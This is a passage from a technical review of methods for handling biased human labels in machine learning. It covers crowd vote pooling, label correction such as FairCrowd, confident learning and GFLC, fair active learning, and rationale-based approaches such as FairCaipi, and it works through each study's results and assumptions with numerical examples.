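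Suppose nine annotators each approve 60% of men and 50% of women. If their votes are independent within each group, the majority approves 73% of men and 50% of women, so the gap grows from 10 points to 23, compared with a bound of 29. One annotator's vote changes the outcome only when the others are tied, so the majority's gap is in effect a sum of the individual gaps, each weighted by the chance of such a tie. Gaps in opposite directions offset each other in this sum, so a crowd whose members favor different groups could be much fairer than its members. The bound does not reflect this, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction.

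Singer and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting in small crowds is a "bias accumulator rather than a filter" is too strong as a general rule. The derivation treats votes as independent within each group, but annotators who see the same application usually agree to some extent about who is qualified. This shared evidence pulls a large, competent crowd towards the true gap. In the paper's simulation, majority voting exaggerated the gap with fewer than about 15 annotators. But both groups had a base rate of one half, and false approvals were as likely as false rejections, so each annotator should on average have approved half of each group. The exaggeration probably came from chance and from counting ties as approvals, so it is weak evidence about prejudice.

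### Enforcing parity on pooled votes

It may be too late to address fairness after annotators' votes have been pooled. Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) studied majority voting and other methods of combining conflicting answers in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*. The consensus labels could still be biased by group, and conventional fairness methods and label-bias corrections did not work on models trained on them.

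FairCrowd, the algorithm that Singer and colleagues propose, adjusts the consensus itself:

1. Any pooling method gives each person a probability of being positive. For majority voting, this is simply the share of positive votes.
2. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap.
3. The algorithm searches for a single number β and sets each group's cut-off at ½ + β/(2π) or ½ − β/(2π), where π is the group's share of the population. The group with too many positive labels gets the higher cut-off.
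4. It labels people above their group's cut-off positive and those below it negative. For people exactly on the cut-off, it decides at random, with probabilities chosen to meet the limit on the gap.

The random step is needed because a few votes can produce only a few different shares. With five annotators, two equal groups and β = 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. All women with two positive votes and all men with three are then exactly at their cut-offs, and giving everyone in each set the same label could overshoot the target.

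No other rule that meets the limit makes fewer errors, provided the probabilities from step 1 are correct. If they are wrong, FairCrowd still meets the limit but may label the wrong people positive.

Singer and colleagues tested it on two collections of human judgements. Crowd Judgement covers 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Groups of 20 online workers read the defendants' profiles and predicted who would reoffend within two years, and the study compared Black and non-Black defendants. The Jigsaw Toxicity sample had 5,000 online comments with a median of four labels each, and the study compared comments that mentioned a discriminated group with those that did not. Singer and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found.

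On both datasets, FairCrowd scored higher than Post_TD, an earlier procedure that flips labels until it reaches parity, and its advantage was largest when the permitted gap was small. Post_TD uses only the final consensus, so it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one. On Crowd Judgement, shrinking the permitted gap from 0.2 to 0.01 barely changed the F1 score of FairCrowd with majority voting, at least when judged against the recorded outcomes.

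The Bayesian vote, with error rates estimated from true labels, was the best starting point on Crowd Judgement, but simple majority voting beat it on Jigsaw. Singer and colleagues say this is because reliable annotators each labelled too few comments to give good estimates of their error rates.

FairCrowd can enforce parity without any true labels, but parity doesn't show which labels are wrong. In the earlier example of 101 annotators who recognise qualified women with probability 0.4, suppose half of each group is qualified. If the annotators never approve unqualified women, qualified women get about 40 votes each and the others get none, so a lower cut-off for women picks out the right people. But if the annotators also approve each unqualified woman with probability 0.6, the majority rejects nearly all the qualified women and approves nearly all the unqualified ones. It therefore approves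 about half of the women, and also half of the men, because it labels the men correctly. With almost no gap to correct, FairCrowd would leave the labels alone although nearly all the women's labels are wrong.

Like any parity rule, it could also change the labels of an unprejudiced crowd if the groups' base rates differed.

### Removing labels the model contradicts

Another approach looks for individual labels that a model confidently contradicts, a technique known as confident learning. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, set out the version with a separate model for each group that their 2025 paper also uses:

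1. Train a model on one group's observed labels and use it to predict the probability of a positive label for each member. Each prediction comes from a version of the model that did not train on that person.
2. Average these probabilities over the people labelled positive to get an upper threshold, and over the people labelled negative to get a lower one.
3. Remove negative labels whose predicted probability is above the upper threshold and positive labels whose probability is below the lower one.
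4. Repeat for the other groups, then train the final model on what remains.

The first hiring example from the discussion of Blum and Stangl's theorem shows why the separation matters. After the annotator's 250 flips, the 500 people in Group B whom the best classifier would approve each have a 45% chance of a positive label, and the other 500 have a 5% chance. With accurate predictions, the thresholds for Group B are 0.41 and 0.20. Since 0.45 is above 0.41, the method removes all 275 negative labels in the first 500, of which 225 are wrong. It also removes the 25 positive labels in the other 500, which are correct, because 0.05 is below 0.20. Ordinary training on the remaining labels then recovers the best classifier.

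Here, confident learning with shared thresholds removes 325 labels, all of them correct, and finds none of the 250 wrong ones. Group A's predicted probabilities are 90% and 10%, which raises the upper threshold to 76%, higher than any predicted probability in Group B.

Separate thresholds don't require equal base rates, unlike most of the corrections in the previous section. If Group B had fewer qualified people and a fair annotator, the method would waste some correct labels but could still find the right classifier. The method does require the label flips to be unrelated to people's other features. If the annotator rejects every qualified woman with an employment gap, the model learns to predict those rejections, so it won't flag them. The model also has to be precise, since the example works by a margin of only 0.04.

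Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated people, 30% of them in a disadvantaged group. They flipped 40% of that group's positive labels and 5% of its negative ones. In the majority group, they flipped 5% of positive labels and 20% of negative ones. They also made the features relate to the labels differently in each group, so that the best dividing lines for the two groups were almost at right angles. Separate models for the two groups found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and a larger share of the labels they removed were wrong. Ordinary confident learning left the disadvantaged group with a higher rate of false negative labels than removing examples at random did.

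Their other test used social media posts with no injected errors. The posts had two kinds of label: a direct answer to whether the post was hate speech, and a more careful measure based on eight separate questions. They treated the careful measure as the truth and looked for errors in the direct answers about posts aimed at young adults and at seniors. The separate models found considerably more errors than ordinary confident learning, with similar precision, and reduced the amount of hate speech missed for both groups. This test is more persuasive than the artificial one because the errors were real, although the eight-question measure also came from human raters.

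In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) also train one model per group, but they run each model on everyone and remove any label that differs from either model's prediction. Women's labels are therefore also compared with the predictions of a model trained on men. This could catch a prejudice that a model trained on women's labels would reproduce, but only if the same features predict the true label in both groups. In the artificial data with perpendicular dividing lines, the method would probably remove many correct labels.

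They also lower the confidence threshold, because correctly labelled members of a small group often get low scores. On artificial data with 40% of the relevant labels flipped in both groups, this cut the error rate from 3.60% to 0.91%.

On four public datasets, the researchers flipped 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels. The table shows the resulting error rate and then the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

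| Dataset | Ordinary confident learning | Zhang and colleagues | Jiang and Nachum's reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 21.5%, 0.16 | 17.5%, 0.09 | 17.5%, 0.10 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 32.1%, 0.19 | 30.1%, 0.16 | 41.2%, 0.04 |
| Law school (passing the bar) | 22.3%, 0.31 | 9.2%, 0.08 | 9.4%, 0.01 |
| Credit (default) | 20.3%, 0.02 | 18.9%, 0.01 | 21.4%, 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently had the smallest fairness violations in this setting, but in their own results reweighting left much smaller gaps on COMPAS and the law school data. Their method was usually more accurate. On COMPAS, reweighting reduced the gap by a further 12 points but made 11 more errors per hundred people.

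### Replacing labels

Removing suspect labels shrinks the dataset, and the loss may fall mostly on the group with the fewest examples. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, flip suspect labels instead. Their method links each person to the ten others with the most similar features and gives each label a score made up of three parts:

- The largest part, with a weight of 0.6, measures how much the label disagrees with the labels of similar people. Before computing it, the method strengthens links within tightly connected clusters and weakens links between clusters.
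- Another part, with a weight of 0.2, is higher when a classifier is unsure about the person.
- The last part, also with a weight of 0.2, measures how much flipping the label would improve demographic parity.

The scores determine which labels to flip, and the parity requirement determines how many. Each group's share of positive labels must end up within 5% of the overall share. If the overall share is 40%, each group's share must be between 38% and 42%, so a group of 1,000 with 300 positive labels needs 80 flips from negative to positive. The method would require these flips even if all 300 labels were correct and the group's true base rate was 30%.

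GFLC's use of uncertainty is also debatable. It gives more points to people for whom the model's predictions are uncertain, but these may just be hard cases with correct labels. Confident learning instead looks for labels that conflict with the model's high-confidence predictions.

Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC on one million bank account applications, 1.15% of them fraudulent. "Positive" here means fraud, so a false positive harms the applicant. They first shuffled the age column, which removed any real relationship between age and fraud, and then corrupted labels only for applicants aged 50 or over. Flipping 5% of this group's fraud labels and 5% of its non-fraud labels raised its apparent fraud rate from about 1.15% to 6%, and about four fifths of its fraud labels were then false.

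The final models were evaluated on a test set with clean labels using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random fraudulent application above a random legitimate one.

| Share of older applicants' labels corrupted | GFLC | Fair-OBNC, an earlier correction method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the two age groups' rates of fraud predictions nearly equal at every cut-off, while Fair-OBNC's rates drifted far apart at high cut-offs. But the comparison somewhat favours GFLC, because its results come from one chosen configuration and Fair-OBNC's are averages over 50 random ones. More importantly, shuffling the ages made the groups' true fraud rates equal, so equal prediction rates were the right target. The experiment shows that GFLC can repair labels when the true rates are equal, but it didn't test how much damage the method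 would do when they differ.

Parikh and colleagues replace the annotator's standard rather than individual labels. In the face experiments described earlier, where only the women's training outlines were too small, their network learns a separate set of adjustments for each group to capture how annotators outlined its faces. When making predictions, the network applies the men's adjustments to everyone, so it outlines women's faces in the style annotators used for men.

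With half of the women's outlines spoiled, this cut the true gap between men's and women's scores from 5.5 points to 0.5. With all of them spoiled, the gap fell from 21.0 points to 8.9. Average accuracy rose in both cases. On photographs of skin lesions, where half of the darker-skinned patients' images had been given looser outlines, the gap fell from 19.6 points to 6.7.

The method requires knowing which group has the better labels. Parikh and colleagues also chose the group automatically, by taking the one with the lower training error in the first five rounds. This worked slightly better on skin lesions but much worse on faces, where it left gaps of 4.2 and 16.1 points. A group may have low training error only because its images are easier, so the researchers recommend having an expert confirm the choice. If all groups have biased labels, the method will apply one group's bias to everyone.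 In hiring, this would mean judging women by the standard the annotator applied to men, which helps only if that standard is sound and the same features indicate qualification in both groups.

### A small trusted sample

A small sample of trustworthy labels can test the assumptions behind all these methods, and sometimes makes them unnecessary.

The labels in the dataset from Favier and colleagues fitted two explanations. The annotator had either rejected one in five qualified women or approved one in five unqualified men. On the first explanation, 10 of the 50 rejected women are qualified, and on the second none are. In a larger population with the same proportions, if the first explanation were true, checking 20 randomly chosen rejected women would turn up about four qualified ones, with only about a 1% chance of finding none. Twenty reliable labels can therefore distinguish between the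 two explanations, which no number of the original labels could do.

Measuring the size of the bias takes more checks. In the hiring example with 1,000 people in Group B, a random check of 200 would include about 100 who are truly positive. If the annotator had rejected half of them, the estimated flip rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Dividing the group's share of positive labels by one minus the flip rate then gives its true base rate, without assuming that it matches Group A's. This calculation assumes that the annotator never approves unqualified people, but that can be checked with the same sample.

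The sample should include labels that look correct as well as suspicious ones. If experts check only the cases a model has flagged, they will miss the errors that the model has learned to reproduce. Sulaiman and Roy describe a medical approach by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) in which a clinician reviews a small set of patient records that must include both correct and incorrect labels. The algorithm learns from this set which kinds of cases tend to have wrong labels, then trains on all the data, weighted accordingly. Unlike separate confident learning, this approach can handle errors that depend on a patient's other features.

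A clinician with the full chart has better evidence than whoever entered the original label. But a checker who adds only another opinion may share the annotator's prejudice and so confirm the biased labels in the sample.

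## Active learning experiments with biased labels

Pooling and correction start with existing labels, while an active learner chooses which people to collect labels for. It can therefore request labels for the people about whom its predictions are currently poor. Several teams have built learners that do this, but tested them as if every label were correct. Li and colleagues (2022) ran two such methods on biased labels and found that the gap between groups could shrink when measured on those labels while growing when measured on the true ones.

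### Choosing queries with fairness in mind

Uncertainty sampling takes no account of groups. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, proposed scoring each unlabelled person x by

α · H(x) + (1 − α) · (F − E[F after labelling x]).

H(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction, F is the current model's unfairness, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The last term is awkward, because the effect of a label depends on what the annotator will answer. The algorithm therefore works through the possible answers:

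1. It supposes that the annotator answers "positive", retrains the model with that label and measures the new model's unfairness.
2. It does the same for "negative".
3. It averages the two results, weighting each by the current model's probability for that answer.
4. It rescales the expected improvement and the entropy so that they are comparable, adds them up, and queries the person with the highest score.

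Suppose the parity gap is 20 percentage points and the model gives a woman a 40% chance of a positive label. Retraining would narrow the gap to 15 points if her label is positive and widen it to 22 if it is negative. The expected gap is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 22 = 19.2 points, so asking for her label would reduce the gap by an expected 0.8 points.

The 40% is a forecast of the annotator's answer. If the annotator is prejudiced, a good forecast includes the prejudice, so the algorithm will estimate little benefit from asking about qualified women whom this annotator tends to reject.

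The algorithm can measure F for demographic parity on the whole original pool, because demographic parity needs no labels. Equalized odds does need them, and the labels collected so far are unsuitable because the algorithm did not choose the labeled people at random. Anahideh and colleagues therefore have the annotator label a small random sample first, and they measure equalized odds on that sample. A biased annotator would then distort both the measurement and the training data.

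Retraining two models for every candidate is slow, so one variant shortlists the people the model is least certain about and computes the fairness term only for them. Another variant adds a second copy of an answer to the training data if that answer actually reduced unfairness.

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler method, adaptive sampling, which repeats three steps: find the group on which the model has the highest loss, draw an example from that group, and update the model. The method aims to minimize the worst-off group's loss. Requiring equal losses across groups instead can make the model worse for the other groups.

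For convex losses, such as the one used in logistic regression, they prove that the worst group's expected loss approaches the best achievable value. After T updates, the gap is at most a constant times 1/√T, plus an error from measuring each group's loss on a finite sample. Because the method could end up training mostly on a group that is simply hard to predict, they suggest mixing in data from the whole population. The theorem concerns loss on the labels the learner receives, so if those labels are biased, the method minimises the wrong loss.

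### Results when the labels count as correct

Anahideh and colleagues tested their method on 5,875 defendants in the COMPAS data and 45,222 people in the Adult data. They started with six labels, stopped at 200, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. When the method targeted parity, unfairness fell substantially and accuracy stayed comparable. Picking the people the model was least certain about and then training with a fairness constraint did not have this effect. The "annotator" in these tests looked up the recorded answer. For COMPAS that was a record of reoffending, and Li and colleagues cite work warning that rearrest is a biased stand-in for reoffending.

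*FALCON* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much weaker effects for the same method. The table shows each method's best demographic parity score on test data, where 1 means no gap between groups.

| Dataset | Starting model | Fair active learning | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long commute, by gender | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.966 |
| Employment, by disability | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.645 |
| Income, by race | 0.355 | 0.366 | 0.816 |
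| COMPAS, by gender | 0.365 | 0.392 | 0.861 |

Tae and colleagues attribute the problem to unwanted labels. Raising women's rate of positive predictions requires training examples of women with positive labels. But the most informative examples are women near the model's dividing line, whose labels could be positive or negative, and a negative label widens the gap. Their algorithm, Falcon, still requests these labels but postpones using any unwanted label. In one run on the commuting data, a simple version of Falcon postponed about 2,900 of 4,000 labels.

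Safer queries are less informative, so Falcon also uses a bandit algorithm to choose how much risk to take. The algorithm tries several levels of risk and shifts towards those that have improved fairness most. However, postponement seems to account for most of the improvement in fairness. When Tae and colleagues added it to the Anahideh method, the equal opportunity score on the employment data rose from 0.192 to 0.727, compared with 0.901 for Falcon. Falcon made models fairer but lowered their accuracy by up to 12 percentage points.

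Falcon treats every answer as correct, but postponement could offset some kinds of prejudice by accident. In the first hiring example, if between 19% and 94% of Group B's negative labels were withheld at random, the group's remaining labels would be mostly positive for people the best classifier would approve and mostly negative for the rest. Withholding two thirds of the negative labels has the same effect as Blum and Stangl's reweighting.

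Like that reweighting, the trick depends on the groups having equal base rates. It also depends on choosing demographic parity as the target. With equal opportunity as the target, Falcon would find nothing to fix in the earlier example of a hundred men and a hundred women, because the gap doesn't appear when it is measured with the annotator's labels.

Adaptive sampling also does well when the labels are correct. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021), adaptive methods produced smaller gaps in risk between groups than uniform sampling. But always choosing the worst-off group could settle on a poor mix of data, so the learner has to keep sampling other groups from time to time. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) compares ways of choosing brain scans for experts to outline, using data designed so that one group's anatomy was harder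 to outline. Choosing scans by overall entropy kept adding ones from the easier group and was often the worst method for both accuracy and fairness. Giving more weight to the group with the poorer results improved both.

Ordinary active learning, with no fairness term, can make a model less fair than its data. In *ReSGrAL*, a 2024 workshop paper, Van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno measured the parity gap between men and women as labels accumulated. On the Adult data, uncertainty sampling could increase the gap faster than it improved accuracy. Part of any such increase comes from ordinary learning, because a model that predicts a low income for everybody has no parity gap, and it acquires one as it learns that the records contain more high earners among men. More worryingly, the model's gap sometimes exceeded the gap in the full dataset. On simpler artificial data, active learning did not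 have this effect.

Their remedy, ReSGrAL, runs active learning separately within each subgroup, in this case each of 13 occupations. After 200 labels, its parity gap was 0.175, compared with 0.275 for a method that queried the most typical people. Van Liebergen and colleagues call the effects modest. The Anahideh method took about 2,000 seconds, compared with 20 for a fairness-aware version of their own method, so they had to run it on a fifth of the data.

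### Five strategies on biased labels

Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the next query:

- Random sampling.
- Uncertainty sampling.
- Adaptive sampling. With probability p, it draws a random example from the group on which the model currently does worse. Otherwise it draws from the whole pool.
- Adaptive sampling with uncertainty, their own variant, which takes the most uncertain example instead of a random one.
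- Fair active learning, the Anahideh method.

Li and colleagues trained every learner on biased labels. They then scored each model on held-out cases, once against the biased labels and once against better ones, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

For the Adult data, the researchers had to invent the better labels. They supposed the model was meant to predict something like the income people's skills deserve, and that men and women were equally likely to deserve a high one. They changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the same share of men and women had positive labels. Each learner started with five men and five women and selected one person at a time to be labeled, up to a limit of 200. The fairness-aware learners were designed to close the gap between men's and women's true positive rates.

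The other dataset had 1,471 Twitter posts, which 170 crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not, with about ten workers per post. For each post, Li and colleagues kept only the label of the worker whose accuracy differed most between posts in African American English and other posts. The better label was an older majority vote of at least three workers, who were told to judge each post in context instead of reacting to particular words. The learners started with ten posts and requested ten more in each of 60 rounds. Here the fairness-aware learners tried to close the gap in false positive rates, the share of inoffensive posts that a model flags.

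As the models received more labels, the observed gap between groups shrank while the true gap widened. With fair active learning on the Adult data, the model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the difference narrowed as labels were added. Measured against the simulated true labels, it was less accurate for women, and both this difference and the gap in true positive rates grew. On the Twitter posts, uncertainty sampling brought the observed accuracy gap close to zero while the gap measured on the better labels widened. The other strategies, including random sampling, produced similar results, so the cause is mainly the labels rather than the choice of queries.

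Simple arithmetic explains the Adult result. If a sample has 300 men and 300 women, and a third of the men and a tenth of the women are recorded as high earners, then 100 men and 30 women have positive labels. To equalise the shares, 70 of the 270 women with negative labels must become positive. The table compares a model that has learned nothing and predicts a low income for everybody with one that has learned the records perfectly.

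| | Predicts low for everybody | Copies the records perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Men's accuracy on recorded labels | 67% | 100% |
| Women's accuracy on recorded labels | 90% | 100% |
| Men's accuracy on simulated true labels | 67% | 100% |
| Women's accuracy on simulated true labels | 67% | 77% |
| Men's true positive rate on simulated true labels | 0% | 100% |
| Women's true positive rate on simulated true labels | 0% | 30% |

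As a model learns, its results move from the left column towards the right. The recorded accuracy gap falls from 23 points to zero, while the simulated true gap rises from zero to 23. Women's accuracy rises throughout, from 67% to 77%, as does their true positive rate, from 0% to 30%, but men's results improve much more. Li and colleagues' statement that "more data can exacerbate bias" therefore refers to the gap between the groups, and doesn't mean that each extra label makes the model worse for women.

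The same numbers explain why the learners misidentified the disadvantaged group. Women's recorded labels are easy to predict because nine out of ten are negative, so even a useless model scores 90% on women and 67% on men. A learner that looks for the group with lower accuracy will pick men and use its labeling budget on them. On the Twitter posts, accuracy against the observed labels was likewise lower for posts not in African American English. A likely reason is that consistent prejudice is easy to learn, since a model can match an annotator who calls almost every post in one dialect offensive by doing the same.

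Biased labels can keep adaptive sampling from helping even when it picks the right group. In the first hiring example, ordinary training rejects everyone in Group B, which contradicts 25% of that group's labels, while its error rate in Group A is 10%. Adaptive sampling would correctly pick Group B, but it would then collect more labels with the same bias, and the model would go on rejecting everyone in that group.

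Finally, the strategy that looked fairest was the least fair. On both datasets, uncertainty sampling had the smallest accuracy gap on the observed labels and the largest on the better ones. A team that used the observed gap to choose between the five strategies would have picked the worst. This, too, follows from the arithmetic on the Adult data. If f is the share of women with negative recorded labels whom the model predicts to be high earners, then

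women's true accuracy = women's recorded accuracy − 23.3 × (1 − 2f) percentage points.

With f at 5%, the deduction from women's accuracy is 21 points and varies little between strategies. Men's accuracy is the same on both sets of labels. The strategy with the smallest lead for women before the deduction therefore has the largest deficit after it. Uncertainty sampling probably came last because it learned the recorded labels fastest.

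### How much the relabelling builds in

Almost all of the accuracy gap on the Adult data comes from the way Li and colleagues made the true labels. They chose the women to relabel at random, so nothing in the data distinguishes those women from the others with low recorded incomes. If the features predicted recorded income perfectly, a model trained on the simulated true labels would make the same predictions as one trained on the records, because 26% of women with low recorded incomes would have a positive true label and "negative" would still be the most accurate guess for every woman in that group. The 23-point gap would therefore remain even with perfect labels.

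With less predictive features, the two models would disagree only about women whose chance of a high recorded income is between about 33% and 50%. The simulation therefore can't show how much harm training on biased labels causes, because most of its gap would remain with better labels. However, it shows that an auditor who has only the records will reach the wrong conclusion about which group the model serves worse.

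This relabelling also breaks Blum and Stangl's assumption that the errors on qualified people are unrelated to their other features. In the simulation, a woman whose features give her a 90% chance of a high recorded income has a 93% chance of a positive true label, so if her true label is positive, her recorded label is almost always positive too. For a woman with a 5% chance of a high recorded income, a positive true label is recorded as positive only 17% of the time. Equal true positive rates on the recorded labels are therefore weak evidence of equal rates on the true labels.

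Demographic parity might have been a better target, since the simulated true labels give men and women equal shares of positives. The Anahideh method can measure parity without any labels, but Li and colleagues used the gap in true positive rates as its fairness measure, so their result doesn't rule out that the method could work with parity.

The Twitter experiment is better evidence, because real people made the errors and a model might be able to learn the pattern in them. But it is a worst case by design, giving every post to the most biased of ten available workers, which few projects would do. Each worker labelled only about 87 posts on average, too few to measure bias precisely, so some of those who looked most biased were probably just careless or unlucky, and some of the mistakes in the data probably don't reflect prejudice. The better labels also come from crowd workers and may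 share some of the bias, in which case, as Li and colleagues point out, the experiment understates the problem.

The models were small by current standards and learned from at most a few hundred labels. For the Twitter posts, their only input was a summary of each post in 100 numbers, built from standard word vectors. A model that uses context better might detect that some labels make no sense, or it might learn the annotator's habits more exactly.

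A larger limitation is that all five learners treated every label as correct. Li and colleagues did not try reweighting, separate confident learning for each group, or a vote among the ten workers who had labelled each post. The experiments show what happens when a learner doesn't correct for label bias, but they don't test whether correcting for it could improve the results.

The measurement problem also appears outside active learning, including in the face experiments described earlier. Parikh and colleagues, who ran those experiments, say there is still a need for ways to mitigate bias when neither the true labels nor the bias is known.

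### Learners that expect mistakes

Other researchers have built active learners for annotators who make mistakes, but mostly to improve overall accuracy. In *Active learning with human heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) replaced the annotator with simple rules that psychologists use to describe quick human judgements. One rule is a short decision tree that checks at most three features and can stop after any of them. The other counts how many features point towards "positive" and compares the total with a threshold. Neither rule involves prejudice, but such rules can still produce label bias. For example, an annotator who checks only for an unbroken work history may judge men fairly well but misjudge women who have taken leave.

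Across 15 datasets, labels from these rules removed most of the benefit of active learning, and some strategies did worse than random sampling. Ravichandran and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its learning curve, which adds up accuracy over all the queries and has a maximum of 393 units. Entropy sampling beat random sampling by about 6 units on average with correct labels, but by only 1.3 units with labels from the rules.

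Ravichandran and colleagues' own strategy selects people whose classification is uncertain but who are unlike the rest of the pool, because the rules tend to go wrong on people close to the median on the important features. The paper reports an 87% improvement over the best alternative, but this figure compares the two methods' leads over random sampling, which are 2.4 and 1.3 units. The areas themselves are 290.7 and 289.6, a difference of 0.4%. The researchers did not measure fairness between groups. Their strategy could improve or worsen it, because preferring unusual people changes how often members of a small group are selected for labelling.

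In a later paper, the team changes what the annotator sees. Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2025), in *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics*, assume that an annotator may judge a case on a single feature, so they hide features that are likely to mislead. For any two features, let a and b be the person's distances from the median on each. The estimated chance of a wrong label, if the annotator relies on the feature with the smaller distance, is

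0.5 − (1/90) · arctan(min(a, b) / max(a, b)),

with the angle in degrees. The chance is 50% when the person is exactly at the median on one feature, and it falls to zero when the two distances are equal. If it exceeds 0.3, which happens when the smaller distance is less than about a third of the larger, the feature with the smaller distance becomes a candidate for hiding. The algorithm hides up to two features per query, but the model still trains on all of them.

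With simulated annotators, this made active learning at least 70% more effective. That figure measures the model's overall performance, not a gap between groups. The formula also ignores how features relate to group membership, so it might hide an applicant's test score and leave their gender visible. A version designed to counter prejudice would hide gender and the features that reveal it. This could prevent biased answers instead of correcting them afterwards, but it would fail if annotators could guess the group from the remaining features.

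*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) presents a method for choosing which images to label when some of the labels may be wrong. The method is for small budgets, where each labelled image has to represent the similar images around it. After each batch, a filter marks labels that look wrong. One simple version trains several models on different parts of the labelled data and marks a label if fewer than half of the models agree with it. The method then treats the area around a marked image as unlabelled, so it may choose another image nearby for labelling.

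This improved results on standard collections of object photographs, but Shafir and colleagues studied accuracy, not fairness between groups of people. If the annotator is prejudiced, the filter could mark correct labels as mistakes, as confident learning can. Asking for more labels on nearby examples wouldn't help either, since the same annotator would provide them.

Shafir and colleagues also adapt the method to errors that cluster in difficult areas, by making the learner less likely to sample near suspicious labels. If it estimates that 30% of labels are wrong, it gives images near a suspicious label 70% of their normal weight. That saves effort when the images are blurred. But if prejudice concentrates the suspicious labels on one group, the learner will request labels for that group less often.

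When several annotators are available, the learner can also choose whom to ask. The method in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* scores each annotator's accuracy and sends the most uncertain examples to the most accurate people, collecting only one label per example. The researchers tested it on 700 music clips that 44 crowd workers had sorted by genre. Most worker and clip pairs had no real label, so the researchers simulated the missing labels using a model of the workers' errors. The method reached an F1 score of 0.682, compared with 0.577 for majority voting and 0.650 when both the clips and the workers were chosen at random. All the scores measure overall performance, and the only fairness concern the paper discusses at length is that weaker annotators never get to prove themselves on hard cases.

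Choosing annotators by a single accuracy score can send queries to the wrong person. Suppose 80% of applicants are men. One annotator is right about 90% of the men and 60% of the women, and another is right about 80% of each. The first is right 84% of the time overall and the second 80%, so the first gets the hardest cases, even when the applicant is a woman. Scoring annotators separately for each group would solve this, but it requires many more trusted labels. In the music experiment, the researchers had 589 answers on clips with known genres, or about 13 per worker. If a fifth of those cases came from a minority group, the estimate of each worker's accuracy for that group would be based on two or three answers.

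## Experiments with rationales and corrected explanations

Every learner in the previous section used only labels from its annotators. A label shows that someone rejected an applicant but not why, so a prejudiced rejection looks the same as a sound one. An annotator's full ranking of ten features has 3,628,800 possible orders, so it can carry up to about 22 bits of information, compared with one bit for a label.

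Most of that extra information is about the annotator, though, and a prejudiced annotator may still rank a respectable feature first. Comparing many cases can still reveal the prejudice. Suppose an annotator cites a gap in employment history when rejecting 30 of 40 women who have one, but only 4 of 40 comparable men. That difference shows a double standard, even if gender never appears in a ranking. None of the experiments below made this comparison.

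### Ranked features in Active Learning++

The method that Ghai and colleagues proposed uses a committee of models to choose queries:

1. The algorithm trains ten models on different random samples of the labelled examples, and queries the example on which they disagree most.
2. The annotator labels it and ranks the features by their importance for that label.
3. The algorithm ranks the features for each model too, by how much each one contributed to that model's prediction.
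4. Models whose ranking is closer to the annotator's get more weight in the choice of the next query.

Kendall's tau measures how close two rankings are. It is the number of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the annotator ranks occupation first, then education, then gender. A model that ranks them occupation, gender, education scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A model that ranks them gender, education, occupation scores −1, so it loses influence.

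This is desirable if the annotator is fair, but if the annotator ranks gender first, the same calculation gives the most influence to models that rely on gender. The ranking affects only which question comes next. The final model learns from the labels, so a fair ranking doesn't correct unfair labels.

Ghai and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, starting with five people from each income class. Over 125 queries and ten repetitions, its mean F1 score was 0.594, compared with 0.568 for an ordinary committee. It needed an average of 11.8 queries to reach a score of 0.54, while the ordinary committee needed 25.9. The rankings therefore contained useful information that the labels lacked.

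However, the "annotator" that supplied the rankings was a logistic regression model fitted to the whole training half of the dataset, not a person. The committee members were also logistic regression models, so each ranking gave them part of what a model of the same type had learned from far more labels. People's rankings would probably be less consistent and harder for the committee to match.

Ghai and colleagues did not measure fairness or report where gender ranked. The simulated annotator had also learned from recorded incomes, so whether it counts as a fair oracle depends on what the final model is for. Ghai's dissertation, three years later, presents the same simulation and results.

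### The FairCaipi loop

A different approach is to have the model give the reasons and a person correct them. CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting published in 2019, works this way, and Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, adapted it to fairness. Their user doesn't have to know the right reasons for a decision, only whether gender is among the model's reasons. On loan applications, the loop runs as follows:

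1. The algorithm trains a model on the labelled cases and shows the user several fairness measures.
2. It queries the case whose score is closest to the cut-off, and the user labels it.
3. If the model's prediction differs from the user's label, the algorithm adds the case with the user's label and starts the next round.
4. If they agree, it shows which features pushed the prediction up or down, using SHAP values.
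5. The user judges the explanation. It is biased if being a woman counted towards a bad credit rating, or being a man towards a good one.
6. If it is biased, the algorithm adds the case together with a counterexample: the same person, with the same label, but of the other gender. Otherwise it adds only the case.

SHAP values divide a prediction among the features. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk at 0.2 without gender or job, 0.3 with gender alone, 0.4 with job alone and 0.6 with both. Adding gender raises the risk by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after job, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. The value for job is 0.25, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.4.

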